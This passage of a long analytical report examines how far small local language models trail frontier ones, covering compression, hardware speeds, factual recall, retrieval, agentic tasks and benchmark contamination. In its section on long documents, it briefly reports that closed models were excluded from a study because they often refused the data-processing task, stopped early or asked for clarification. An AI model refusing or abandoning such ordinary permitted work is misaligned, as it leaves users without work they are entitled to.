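| Maths | 95.3 | 91.7 | 1.8 times |
| Programming | 88.7 | 81.9 | 1.6 times |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.1 | 73.4 | 1.6 times |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 66.0 | 1.7 times |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 65.8 | 1.6 times |
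| Vision | 72.6 | 59.6 | 1.5 times |

PrismML says maths and programming are nearly untouched and tool use stays within a few points, but tool use fell by 14 points. Maths looks safer mainly because the original model got almost everything right. Errors rose by a slightly larger proportion in maths than in tool use.

The even spread of errors is still impressive. In the ordinary 2-bit version, errors rose more than sixfold on AIME and 1.7-fold on MMLU-Redux. PrismML's method seems to have avoided that sharp loss of accuracy in long reasoning, with a file less than half the size of the ordinary version's.

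No independent laboratory is known to have repeated these tests. PrismML says Bonsai is not yet strong at long programming tasks, in which a model edits several files and tests its own work.

PrismML also offers a ternary version, which allows zero as a third value. It averages 80.5 across all 15 tests, compared with 76.1 for the 1-bit version and 85.1 for the original. The file should take up 5.9 GB, but current software stores each value in two bits, which makes it 7.2 GB and too large for an iPhone app.

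Going from the 17.6 GB 4-bit file to 3.9 GB is like halving its size 2.2 times. At the densing law's rate, better models would take almost eight months to achieve the same reduction. Bonsai came out less than three months after Qwen3.6 27B but scored nine points lower, so the actual time saved for phones is less than this comparison suggests.

### How DeepSeek V4 Flash fits on a laptop

At 16 bits per parameter, the 284 billion parameters of DeepSeek V4 Flash would take up 568 GB. The version for a 128 GB MacBook Pro takes up 80.8 GB, an average of about 2.3 bits per parameter. It uses about 2 bits for the experts that the router chooses between, and 8 bits for the attention layers, the output layer and the experts that process every token.

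Including scales, the two formats take about 2.06 and 8.5 bits per parameter. The file size implies that only about 3% of the parameters use the higher precision, which adds roughly 10 GB.

This division makes sense because an error in an optional expert affects only the tokens sent to it, while an error in an attention layer affects every token. A uniform 4-bit version would need around 185 GB by the usual rule of thumb.

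Another option is to keep part of the model on the laptop's SSD and load experts when the router picks them. Geeky Gadgets claims that a 1.6-trillion-parameter model reached 11 tokens per second on a standard laptop with such techniques. That is hard to believe, because even at 2.3 bits per parameter the model would take up 460 GB, and an SSD is many times slower than memory.

### Speculative decoding

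Speculative decoding, like the multi-token prediction in Qwen3.8 27B, produces several tokens from each reading of the parameters, but it uses a small helper model to draft the tokens for the main model to check.

The check compares probabilities. If the main model gives a drafted token at least as high a probability as the helper did, it keeps the token. Otherwise it keeps the token with a probability of

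p_main ÷ p_helper

If the helper gave a token a 60% probability and the main model gives it 45%, the software keeps the token three times out of four. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the helper gave a lower probability than the main model did. Every token is then exactly as likely to appear as if the main model had run alone, so the answers are no worse.

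PrismML's helper for the ternary Bonsai drafts four tokens at a time. On an H100, a data-centre chip, each pass of drafting and checking yielded an average of about 3.7 tokens, but speed rose only from 98 to 132 tokens per second, a factor of 1.34. Each pass therefore took nearly three times as long as writing one token normally. The method brought no gain on Apple laptops, and PrismML leaves it off by default.

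Multi-token prediction needs spare memory, and vLLM did not have enough on a single RTX 5090 to use it. Neither method changes the model's test scores, but both matter for the lag because they make large dense models fast enough to use on slower machines.

### Qwen3.8 27B on real machines

A model processes the whole prompt before it generates an answer. It can process many prompt tokens at once, so the speed of this step depends mostly on how fast the chip calculates rather than on memory bandwidth. A machine can be fast at one step and slow at the other, and poor software can slow down either.

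For example, Tom's Hardware measured a half-hour wait for the first word on an RTX 5090 running llama.cpp. The RTX 4090 also slowed down sharply on long texts with that program, but the older RTX 3090 didn't. The DGX Spark often finished long requests well before the RTX 5090, despite having less than a sixth of its memory bandwidth. vLLM avoided the fault but was hard to start, because the testers had to set aside 64 GB on disk, on top of their PC's 64 GB of main memory, before it would load the model.

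Memory was the main problem on 24 GB cards. PrismML estimates that a 4-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B needs 25.6 GB with 100,000 tokens of text and a 16-bit cache. This explains why Tom's Hardware had to compress the cache to 8 bits on the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090.

The table adds two small desktops from Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Nvidia's RTX Spark mini PC*.

| Machine | Memory | Price | Writing speed, tokens per second |
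|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | close to $7,000 (card only) | about 20 with vLLM, almost 60 with SGLang |
| Two RTX 5090s | 64 GB | over $13,000 (whole PC) | 100–110 with vLLM and multi-token prediction |
| Asus mini PC, Nvidia RTX Spark chip | 128 GB | $6,999 | 26–31 |
| Geekom mini PC, AMD Ryzen AI Max 395 chip | 128 GB | about $4,000 | 21–24 |

The AMD chip reads 256 GB per second, so with the usual 17.77 GB file it could generate at most 14 tokens per second. Tom's Guide measured well over 20, which suggests that its tests used multi-token prediction or a smaller file. The speeds in the table are therefore only roughly comparable. On these short prompts, the Nvidia machine started answering within 1 second and the AMD machine within 2.5 seconds.

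Agent programs spend much of their time processing input, because they keep feeding files and results back to the model. Tom's Hardware replayed recorded agent sessions with Qwen3.8 27B on the Mac Studio and the Dell machine. The Mac has more than four times the memory bandwidth but finished only a little more than twice as fast.

### How much did each contribute?

The size of the reference model that a graphics card can match is

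effective parameters = usable memory × 8 ÷ bits per parameter × capability density

Doubling any factor on the right has the same effect as halving the bits, so their contributions can be counted in doublings. The table runs from early March 2023, just before llama.cpp was released, with 16-bit models on a 24 GB card, to August 2026, with 4-bit models on a 32 GB card. For better models, it uses two rates, 3.5 months per doubling from the densing law and 7.5 months from *The Price of Progress*.

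| Source of progress | Change | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger card | usable memory from 21 to 29 GB | 0.5 | 3–6% |
| Compression | from 16 to 5.2 bits per parameter | 1.6 | 12–21% |
| Better models | 41 months of rising density | 5.5–11.7 | 72–85% |

The slower rate measures the computing required rather than model size, so the share of progress due to better models is probably nearer the top of its range. That share includes gains from longer training, better data and distillation. The densing law doesn't cover reasoning models or any model released after April 2025, so extending it to August 2026 is an assumption.

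The doublings also show how much longer the lag would be without compression or the larger card. Without 4-bit compression, small models would need another 6 to 12 months to reach the same score. Compression also lowers scores by 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis index, or about a month of frontier progress, so it shortens the lag by 5 to 11 months overall. The larger card shortens it by 2 to 4 months when the best small model needs the extra memory. Qwen3.8 27B doesn't need it, since it fits on a 24 GB card.

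K2 Horizon 7B allows a rough check of the estimate for compression, because it would fit on an RTX 5090 even at 16 bits. In late November 2026, it was at most 16 months behind the frontier, while the best compressed model for a graphics card was seven to nine months behind. The difference of up to nine months is within the estimated range.

On a 128 GB laptop, increases in memory have contributed nothing since November 2023. Going from ordinary 4-bit files to the 2.3 bits of DeepSeek V4 Flash adds 1.2 doublings, before subtracting the greater loss of quality.

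Memory and compression don't explain why the lag is shorter now than it was for GPT-4. Gemma 2 27B matched GPT-4 on GPQA after 15 months, and Qwen3.8 27B was about five months behind on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out. These lags come from different tests, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But both models fit on a 24 GB card at about 4 bits, so the fall must have come almost entirely from better small models and from other companies no longer having to learn how to build a model like GPT-4 at any size.

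## Which abilities reach small models quickly, and which lag?

Small models have matched frontier models on competition maths and short programming tasks within about four months, and have sometimes beaten them at following instructions. They lag most in recalling obscure facts. A typical model that fits on a graphics card still recalls fewer of these than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023. The lag on long multi-step tasks falls between these extremes and varies a lot from test to test.

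The table lists the abilities in rough order of lag. Two rows come from *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), which tested GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters on 30 tasks of increasing difficulty. The small models fit on a graphics card unless the table names another device.

| Ability and test | Frontier model | Small model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
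| Instruction following (LiveBench) | none scored higher | Llama 3.3 70B, December 2024 (64 GB laptop) | none | Willison |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | o1-mini: 64, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: 73, 20 January 2025 | 4 months | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Short coding tasks (LiveCodeBench) | o1-mini: 54, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: 57, 20 January 2025 | 4 months | *DeepSeek-R1* |
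| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | Claude Opus 4.6: 73, February 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B: 84, 14 August 2026 | 6 months | Qwen |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | GPT-4o: 49, 13 May 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview: 56, 28 November 2024 | 6.5 months | Epoch AI |
| Tool use (AgentFloor, all tasks) | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | best model up to 32 billion parameters, by May 2026 | 9 months at most | Karmakar and Chatterjee |
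| Long tasks in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Claude Opus 4.6: 78, February 2026 | **not matched** in August 2026 (Qwen3.8 27B: 73) | over 6 months | Qwen |
| Long-horizon planning (AgentFloor) | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | **not matched** by May 2026 | about 9 months or more | Karmakar and Chatterjee |
| Recall of obscure facts | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 62, March 2023 | **not matched** by a typical 27-billion-parameter model (about 47) by June 2026 | over 3 years | *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* |
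| Long documents | – | – | unknown | – |

The rows come from different years, so small differences between them mean little. The maths and coding lags are also shorter than typical, because DeepSeek released its small models on the same day as the large model they were distilled from.

Newer scores show a similar order. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen3.8 27B scored 90.3 on a later version of LiveCodeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6, a model six months older, scored 88.8. Qwen trailed Claude by about two points on GPQA Diamond, 89.2 to 91.3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions from many fields that often require specialist knowledge, it scored 30.8 to Claude's 40.0.

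Software can check maths answers, short programs and whether a response follows many formatting instructions, so these tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning. Distillation also improves reasoning more than knowledge.

### Why facts take up space

A language model without outside help can only draw on what is in its parameters and its prompt. A well-trained model can store multiplication compactly because one rule covers every case, but no rule gives the year a particular museum opened, so the model has to have stored that year.

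If a founding year can be anything from about 1500 to 2025, there are roughly 500 possibilities, and it takes log₂(500) ≈ 9 bits to pick one out. Experiments cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* put a model's capacity at between 2 and 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At the lower figure, a 27-billion-parameter model could hold

27 billion × 2 = 54 billion bits, or 6.75 GB

54 billion ÷ 9 = 6 billion founding years

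No real model gets near six billion, because it also has to store which institution each year belongs to and needs parameters for grammar and reasoning. A fact usually has to appear many times in the training text before the model can recall it. The paper cites another estimate that storing all of Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Capacity grows in proportion to size, so a 27-billion-parameter model trained the same way could hold less than 3% of Wikidata.

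The same arithmetic limits how far a model can be compressed without losing facts. The 1-bit version of Bonsai 27B uses 1.125 bits per parameter, or about 30 billion bits. If the original model held 54 billion bits of facts, the compressed one would have to lose at least 44% of them. A 4-bit version has enough room for all of them.

### The Incompressible Knowledge Probes study

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tested whether newer models store facts more efficiently than older ones of the same size. He used 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones. Another 557 came from Wikidata and cover facts like the founding year of a university or bridge. A further 345 ask for a named computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Li added the remaining 97 by hand or from other sources.

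Each question's tier depends on the smallest of six models that can answer it. From the first tier to the sixth, these models are Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 235B, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The seventh tier contains the questions that none of the six answered.

A model's score is the average share of questions it answers correctly across the seven tiers. Among 93 open-weight models, from 0.135 billion to 1,600 billion parameters, scores rose with the logarithm of size. The fitted line is approximately

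score = 24 + 16 × log₁₀(billions of parameters)

so a model ten times larger answers about 16 more questions in every hundred. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicts the score much better than the number active for each token.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Typical 7-billion-parameter model (phone) | about 38 |
| Typical 27-billion-parameter model (graphics card) | about 47 |
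| Typical 284-billion-parameter model (128 GB laptop at about 2 bits) | about 63, before losses from compression |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62 |
| GPT-4 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 |

The first three scores come from the line, and individual models can differ from it by several points. The 128 GB laptop can hold larger mixture-of-experts models, which should store considerably more knowledge than the models that fit on a graphics card. These scores reflect that advantage, while the Artificial Analysis index largely does not.

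On MMLU, an exam of more common knowledge, a laptop-sized model had passed GPT-3.5 within a year.

To look for progress over time, Li took 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

score = b₀ + b₁ × log₁₀(billions of parameters) + b₂ × months

If factual knowledge followed the densing law, models of a fixed size would gain 1.29 percentage points a month, or about 15 a year. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, or 1.6 a year. The 95% range is −0.04 to +0.33 points a month, so the true gain could easily be zero.

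The data don't rule out slow progress, though. At the top of that range, models would gain 4 points a year, and the size needed for a given score would halve about every 14 months, which is still four times slower than the densing law.

The same calculation for other tests shows how unusual this is.

| Test | Open-weight models compared | Gain per month at a fixed size, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 2.0 |
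| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.8 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.6 |
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

Scores on GPQA Diamond rose 15 times as fast as scores on questions about obscure facts. SimpleQA scores are consistent with Li's result, but ten models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### How far to trust the study

Li says that his AI agents produced the first version of the paper, with its code and data, in about four days, and that nobody reviewed it before he posted it. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code did not treat wrong answers the way the paper described. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, many of whom share a name with someone else.

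Correcting these problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from around 9 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC don't trust their own figure either. But the finding about time held in every check they tried, including using separate baselines for each company and removing the open models that define the tiers. Li has since revised the paper, removing 89 faulty questions from the scoring and replacing his single estimates with wide ranges.

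Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller model in the ladder had answered them and a larger one had not, so scores rise with model size partly because of how the questions were chosen. It is less clear why this selection would hide progress over time, and SimpleQA, which Li didn't build, shows the same pattern.

### Is the line between skill and fact clean?

The evidence supports a difference in degree more than a sharp boundary, because recall itself involves some skill. In a test of 30 models with and without written reasoning, reasoning raised scores by 2.3 points on average, and by 17 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It helped most on questions of medium difficulty and not at all on the hardest, which is consistent with reasoning helping a model find facts it has stored but not supplying missing ones.

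Scores also depend on how often a model declines to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51, compared with 73 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the older model declined 15%. Nvidia made Nemotron 70B by further training Llama 3.1 70B, so it is unlikely to store many more facts. But it scored like a model of 490 billion parameters, while Llama scored like one of roughly 250 to 300 billion.

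Those figures raise a more serious doubt about the word "incompressible". If Llama 3.1 70B can recall as much as a typical model four times its size, typical models are probably well short of their limit. Developers may have made little progress on obscure facts because they spent their effort and training data on maths, programming and tool use. Li's regression can't distinguish this explanation from a physical limit.

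A model is also more likely to store facts that appear often in its training text. For a set of Wikidata entities, visits to an entity's Wikipedia page predicted fairly well whether models answered questions about it correctly. Models gave the founding years of academic journals more accurately than those of towns, probably because journals appear constantly in references. A developer who wanted a small model to answer questions on a particular subject could train it on more text about that subject.

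Still, independent tests show the same split between skills and facts. *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5 27B equalled GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting on the Artificial Analysis index. On AA-Omniscience, the company's factual test, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a refusal counts as neither. GPT-5 also scored −10 at its low setting, so more reasoning did not improve its result.

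Pairs of models from the same developer make a fairer comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Inkling Small, which is still too large for consumer hardware, answered 31% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, while the larger Inkling answered 40%. But the small model did better than the larger one on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks.

A June 2026 study of tasks done without written reasoning provides similar evidence. In that study, Gemma 4 31B matched models more than 30 times its size. On Li's questions, by contrast, a model 30 times larger scores about 23 points higher.

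### Can search replace memory?

A small model doesn't have to remember a fact that it can look up. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents or the web and puts the most relevant passages in the prompt. Disk space is cheap compared with graphics memory. A 1 TB drive holds 8 trillion bits, and a model would need 4 trillion parameters to store that much at 2 bits each. (Ordinary text uses far more bits per fact than a model does, so the comparison flatters the drive.)

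*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes systems from before ChatGPT, such as RETRO, which showed that a model with a large external collection of text could match bigger models that had none.

Retrieval partly makes up for the knowledge small models lack. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) reports results on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, a specialised branch of physics. Gemma 4 scored 34.7 from memory and 48.5 or 49.4 with search, depending on which of two systems it used. It improved mainly because it made fewer serious physics errors. The frontier model GPT-5.4 gained much less, presumably because it already knew more of the material. Even with search, Gemma stayed below the best four models tested. The two search systems performed equally well within the margin of error, but one used 3.4 times as many tokens, which would matter on a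 slow home machine.

Very small models may not be able to use the passages they retrieve. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested five models with 0.36 to 8 billion parameters. Even when the passages were certain to contain the answer, models with fewer than 7 billion parameters failed 85 to 100% of the time on questions they couldn't answer unaided. Retrieval did more harm than good for models of this size.

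That result should worry anyone who hopes to combine a phone-sized model with a search engine. But the tested models came from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, all released in 2024, and small models have since become much better at working with text. The test is worth repeating with K2 Horizon 7B or MiniCPM5-2B.

A model must also detect when it needs to search. Small models do this poorly, according to *Evolve* (2026), which proposes a system that looks up every factual question regardless of the model's confidence. This avoids the problem but takes extra time. Models from different developers differ greatly in how often they answer when they don't have the correct answer. On Li's harder questions, when Google's smaller Gemma models didn't give a correct answer, they gave a wrong one 89 to 97% of the time and almost never replied that they didn't know.

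Search works best when a question has a definite answer in one place. It helps less when the hard part is remembering that something relevant exists. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease won't think to look it up, and a small model can fail in the same way.

### Long documents

Retrieval and long tasks both require a model to use a long prompt reliably. Many small models now accept 128,000 tokens or more, but a model that accepts a prompt that long does not necessarily use it well.

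*Staying on Task* (2026) tests eight open-weight models, four of them with 30 to 35 billion parameters, on data-processing tasks of increasing length. Accuracy fell as the input grew towards 128,000 tokens. Unexpectedly, removing the row numbers from a table hurt accuracy more than shuffling the rows but keeping the numbers, apparently because the models used the numbers to find their place.

These results don't measure a lag. The researchers turned off reasoning where they could and minimized it elsewhere. They excluded closed models because those models often refused the task, stopped early or asked for clarification.

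### Long multi-step tasks

Small models have improved quickly at agentic tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a model completes tasks by typing commands into a terminal, Qwen3.6 27B scored 59.3%, according to *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2*. The much larger Qwen3.5 397B scored 52.5%, and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 scored 50.8%. Gemma 4 31B, released the same month as Qwen3.6 27B, scored only 42.9%. On this test, how a model is trained evidently matters more than its size.

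Small models have also overtaken GPT-5 at its lower settings. In April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of agentic tasks, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at the medium setting. On a harder version of Terminal-Bench, Gemma 4 31B scored 36% and GPT-5 at the low setting scored 27%.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found a weakness that these averages don't show. Small and medium-sized models could handle most short, structured tool calls, and the best of them equalled GPT-5 over all 30 tasks. GPT-5 remained ahead on tasks that required coordinating many steps under constraints, although it wasn't reliable on those either. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest using small models for routine steps and a frontier model only for hard planning.

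The results for operating a computer look better, but they need more caution. OSWorld-Verified measures how well a model uses ordinary desktop software by looking at the screen. Alibaba reports 84.3 for Qwen3.8 27B, 72.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for Qwen3.6 27B. Meta reports 75.6 for Qwen3.6 27B, about 12 points higher than Alibaba does, and that difference is larger than most of the gaps these tests are supposed to measure. Both companies list 65.9 for Muse Glimmer, so they seem to be describing the same test. If Meta's figure is right, a small model passed Claude Opus 4.6 in April, after less than three months rather than six.

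Alibaba reported that Qwen3.8 27B scored 61.7 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests work on real software projects, compared with 53.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. These scores aren't directly comparable, because Alibaba took Claude's from the official results but ran its own models on a corrected set of problems with different software. The improvement between two Qwen models is more convincing, because Alibaba ran both itself. The score on DeepSWE 1.1, another software test, rose from 13.3 to 42.2 in under four months.

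The largest known gap between small models and the frontier is in professional work. GDPval-AA compares models' work on tasks from economically important occupations and gives each model an Elo rating, with human work set at 1,000. Artificial Analysis rated Muse Glimmer at 953 in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 led at about the same time with 1,852, according to *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* from The Decoder. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* confirms that the frontier ratings come from the same version of the test. A gap of 899 points means Glimmer's work would win fewer than one in 100 comparisons with Opus 5's. Glimmer wasn't the best small model for long, so Qwen3.8 27B may well be closer to the frontier.

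Part of that difference comes from how much work a model can do in a practical amount of time. The Decoder reports that Qwen3.8 Max, Alibaba's largest model, gained 468 points over its predecessor while using 64 steps per task instead of 14. The amount of text it processed grew 15-fold, because the test sends the whole history back to the model at every step. A data centre can handle that load, but on a laptop the same approach could turn a task of minutes into one of hours, even if the small model got every step right.

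### How long a task can a small model complete?

Even at a constant error rate, success falls quickly as tasks get longer, and real models can do worse than a constant rate would predict. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tests nine models on a task that needs 2 to 16 steps. Eight of them had perfect or near-perfect scores at two steps, but the success rates of all nine had collapsed by 16. Qwen2.5 72B succeeded every time at two and four steps but only about one time in eight at 16.

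Those numbers imply that errors become more frequent as a task goes on, perhaps because the model has more text to keep track of. At a constant error rate, a model that succeeded one time in eight over 16 steps would get each step right 88% of the time and finish only about 59% of the four-step tasks. A perfect score on a short task is therefore weak evidence that a model can complete a longer one. Every model in the study did much worse on long tasks, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

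METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The paper covers frontier models but skips some releases, and no time horizon is known for a model that fits on one consumer device.

The nearest measurement is for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter open-weight model. According to a comment on *How far behind are open models*, METR put its time horizon at 58 minutes in November 2025, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet from nine months earlier. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was only 15 minutes. Qwen3.6 27B later outscored the newer Kimi K2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the best small models of 2026 might manage an hour or more, though this is a guess because METR uses different tasks.

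*When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) uses more relevant hardware, a 16 GB gaming card. It tests 15 open-weight models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on tasks of up to 150 steps. But it counts simple steps of fixed kinds, such as keeping a running calculation correct, and these steps can't be converted into hours of human work.

### Small models trained for one task

The lag can disappear or even reverse on a narrow task with good training examples, such as relation extraction. Given the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", a relation extraction program should return the two names and the relation between them, "place of birth". Companies and researchers use this to turn large collections of text into databases.

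In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) fine-tuned five models with 0.36 to 3 billion parameters on labelled examples from news, Wikipedia, other web text and fiction. They used QLoRA, which keeps the original parameters in 4-bit form and trains small add-on modules, so they could work on a 24 GB consumer graphics card. They compared the results with those of frontier models given only brief instructions and no examples.

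The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of true relations it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | Fine-tuned small model | GPT-5.4, instructions only |
|---|---|---|
| General texts, average | 0.83 (0.5 billion parameters) | 0.69 |
| Biographical, a test labelled by people | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Literary texts, average of two tests | 0.83 | 0.58 |

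Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66 on the general texts. The half-billion-parameter model that beat both needs about 0.3 GB when quantized to 4 bits, so it fits on almost any phone.

The frontier models were at a disadvantage because the fine-tuned models had seen thousands of examples of each dataset's conventions about what counts as a relation. A few examples in the prompt might have helped GPT-5.4 considerably. The literary average is especially doubtful because GPT-4o, rather than people, labelled one of the two tests, so a model trained on that data could score well partly by learning to label as GPT-4o does. The Biographical result is more trustworthy because people labelled the data, and it shows a smaller lead.

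Christou and Tsoumakas make much the same point. A version of RoBERTa, a much older kind of model that can only classify text, also beat both frontier models on the general texts after training on the same kind of data, so the advantage came from the labelled examples and not from recent progress in small language models. Using larger models helped little, and extra training on unlabelled fiction made no practical difference.

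The researchers didn't test their specialist models on types of text they weren't trained on. A user with one repetitive job and a few thousand labelled examples may not have to wait for small models to catch up, but needs new examples for each new job.

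## Do small models hold up outside benchmarks?

Small models mostly hold up on routine work, such as answering everyday questions, pulling facts out of text and looking things up in a set of documents. On harder, less familiar problems, they are probably two to four months further behind the frontier than public benchmarks suggest. The evidence for that estimate is thin because few studies test small and frontier models on the same new questions.

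### How a benchmark can flatter a small model

Most benchmarks are public. Websites copy the questions, often with the answers, and developers then collect those websites as training data. Researchers call this contamination. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions, and would otherwise get a share a of them right, its score rises by

gain = c × (1 − a)

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of contamination in 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions. If a model would otherwise score 70%, memorising all of those questions would raise its score by about 4 points (0.138 × 0.30). The paper estimates a gain of 3 to 5 points, depending on the subject.

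A weaker model gains more from the same leak, because it would have got more of the leaked questions wrong. A model with a true score of 50% gains 7 points, while one with a true score of 90% gains just over 1. But a large model can memorise more of what it reads, so it isn't obvious which model benefits more overall.

Timing probably matters more. A small model that catches up with a frontier model is always the newer of the two, so the benchmark questions have had longer to spread across the web before its training. Suppose a small model would score 65% on questions it had never seen, but has memorised 13.8% of the test. It would score almost 70% and appear to match a frontier model that scored 70% before the questions leaked. Frontier scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about two points a month up to o1. At that rate, the five extra points would make the lag look more than two months shorter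 than it is.

Developers can also raise a score by training on similar questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports finding training data that contained reworded versions of 78% of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and exact copies of half the logic puzzles in a test called ZebraLogic. Training on duplicates also raised scores on other questions from the same benchmark that the model had never seen in any form, so testing a model on new questions in the same style won't reveal that it trained on duplicates. Some of the gain is real, since practising logic puzzles does make a model better at solving them.

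Finally, developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a model is three points behind the frontier on average, and the difference varies from test to test with a standard deviation of four points. If the developer publishes only the better half of its results, the average published difference is about −3 + 0.8 × 4 = +0.2 points. The model looks level with the frontier, although every published score is correct.

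The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern for DeepSeek V4. The model was roughly on par with frontier US models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, but behind on several that DeepSeek had left out. According to a comment on *How far behind are open models*, CAISI measured 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, but its chart of the omitted benchmarks is also selective, because it includes only those on which DeepSeek lagged.

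DeepSeek V4 Pro is also far too large for consumer hardware, so its results are weak evidence about small models. An article in the newsletter Interconnects suggests that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than their US rivals do, but calls it "incredibly naive and incorrect" to explain the Chinese developers' success by overfitting alone.

### Fresh and rewritten questions

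In the best-known check, researchers commissioned more than a thousand new school maths questions in the style of GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reported that some models scored up to 13 points lower on the new questions than on GSM8K, though a later version of the paper reduced that figure to 8. Several families of mostly small open models, including Phi and Mistral, did consistently worse on the new questions, while frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop.

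Large models also lost points in later work. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tested six models, most of them large, on 100 MMLU questions reworded to refer to their subject indirectly. Average accuracy fell by 7.0 points overall and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The indirect questions may simply be harder. None of the open models tested fits on a gaming graphics card.

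Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) provide a better comparison of model sizes in *From Small to Large*. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on medical exam questions, first with the answer choices and then without. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the free-text answers. The gap between smaller and larger models grew from 10.1 points with the choices to 13.4 without them, and it grew in all six pairs.

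| Change to the test | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| New school maths questions (2024) | down by up to 13 points in some families | little or no drop at the frontier |
| Medical questions without answer choices (2026) | down 3.3 points more than the larger models | average for all models falls from 82.3% to 50.9% |
| Newer clinical cases instead of older licensing questions (2026) | down 12.3 points | down 7.7 points |

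A simple explanation for the medical results is that a model without answer choices has to recall the diagnosis instead of recognising it, and small models store fewer facts. The newer clinical cases may also be harder. Memorised questions don't seem to explain the results. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models managed this for about one question in four, which suggests they had seen those before, but they answered the rest just as accurately.

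The pairs aren't a clean comparison of home and data-centre models. One of the "smaller" models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is too large for any gaming card, while one of the "larger" ones, MedGemma 27B, fits on a 24 GB card. The small models also include Llama 3.1 8B, which was over two years old when it was tested.

*How far behind are open models* gives the only estimate in months. It covers nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are mostly secret. In May 2026, open models of any size were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI's average of 4 months on the ECI is close to the public figure.

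Contamination and benchmark tuning may not explain all of the roughly four-month difference. The private tests include research-level maths and abstract puzzles, and open models could be weaker at those tasks for other reasons. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one private maths test, which may have helped its models reach a given score earlier. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. All three would make the gap on private tests too large. But developers also train for the kinds of tasks in private tests, so the analysis suggests the gap in real work could be even larger.

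### A million queries

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of small models on everyday requests. More than 20 local models answered about a million single-turn queries, meaning questions with no follow-up. Half were prompts people had sent to ChatGPT. Most of the rest were reasoning problems from the NaturalReasoning dataset, and 38,500 came from two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level SuperGPQA.

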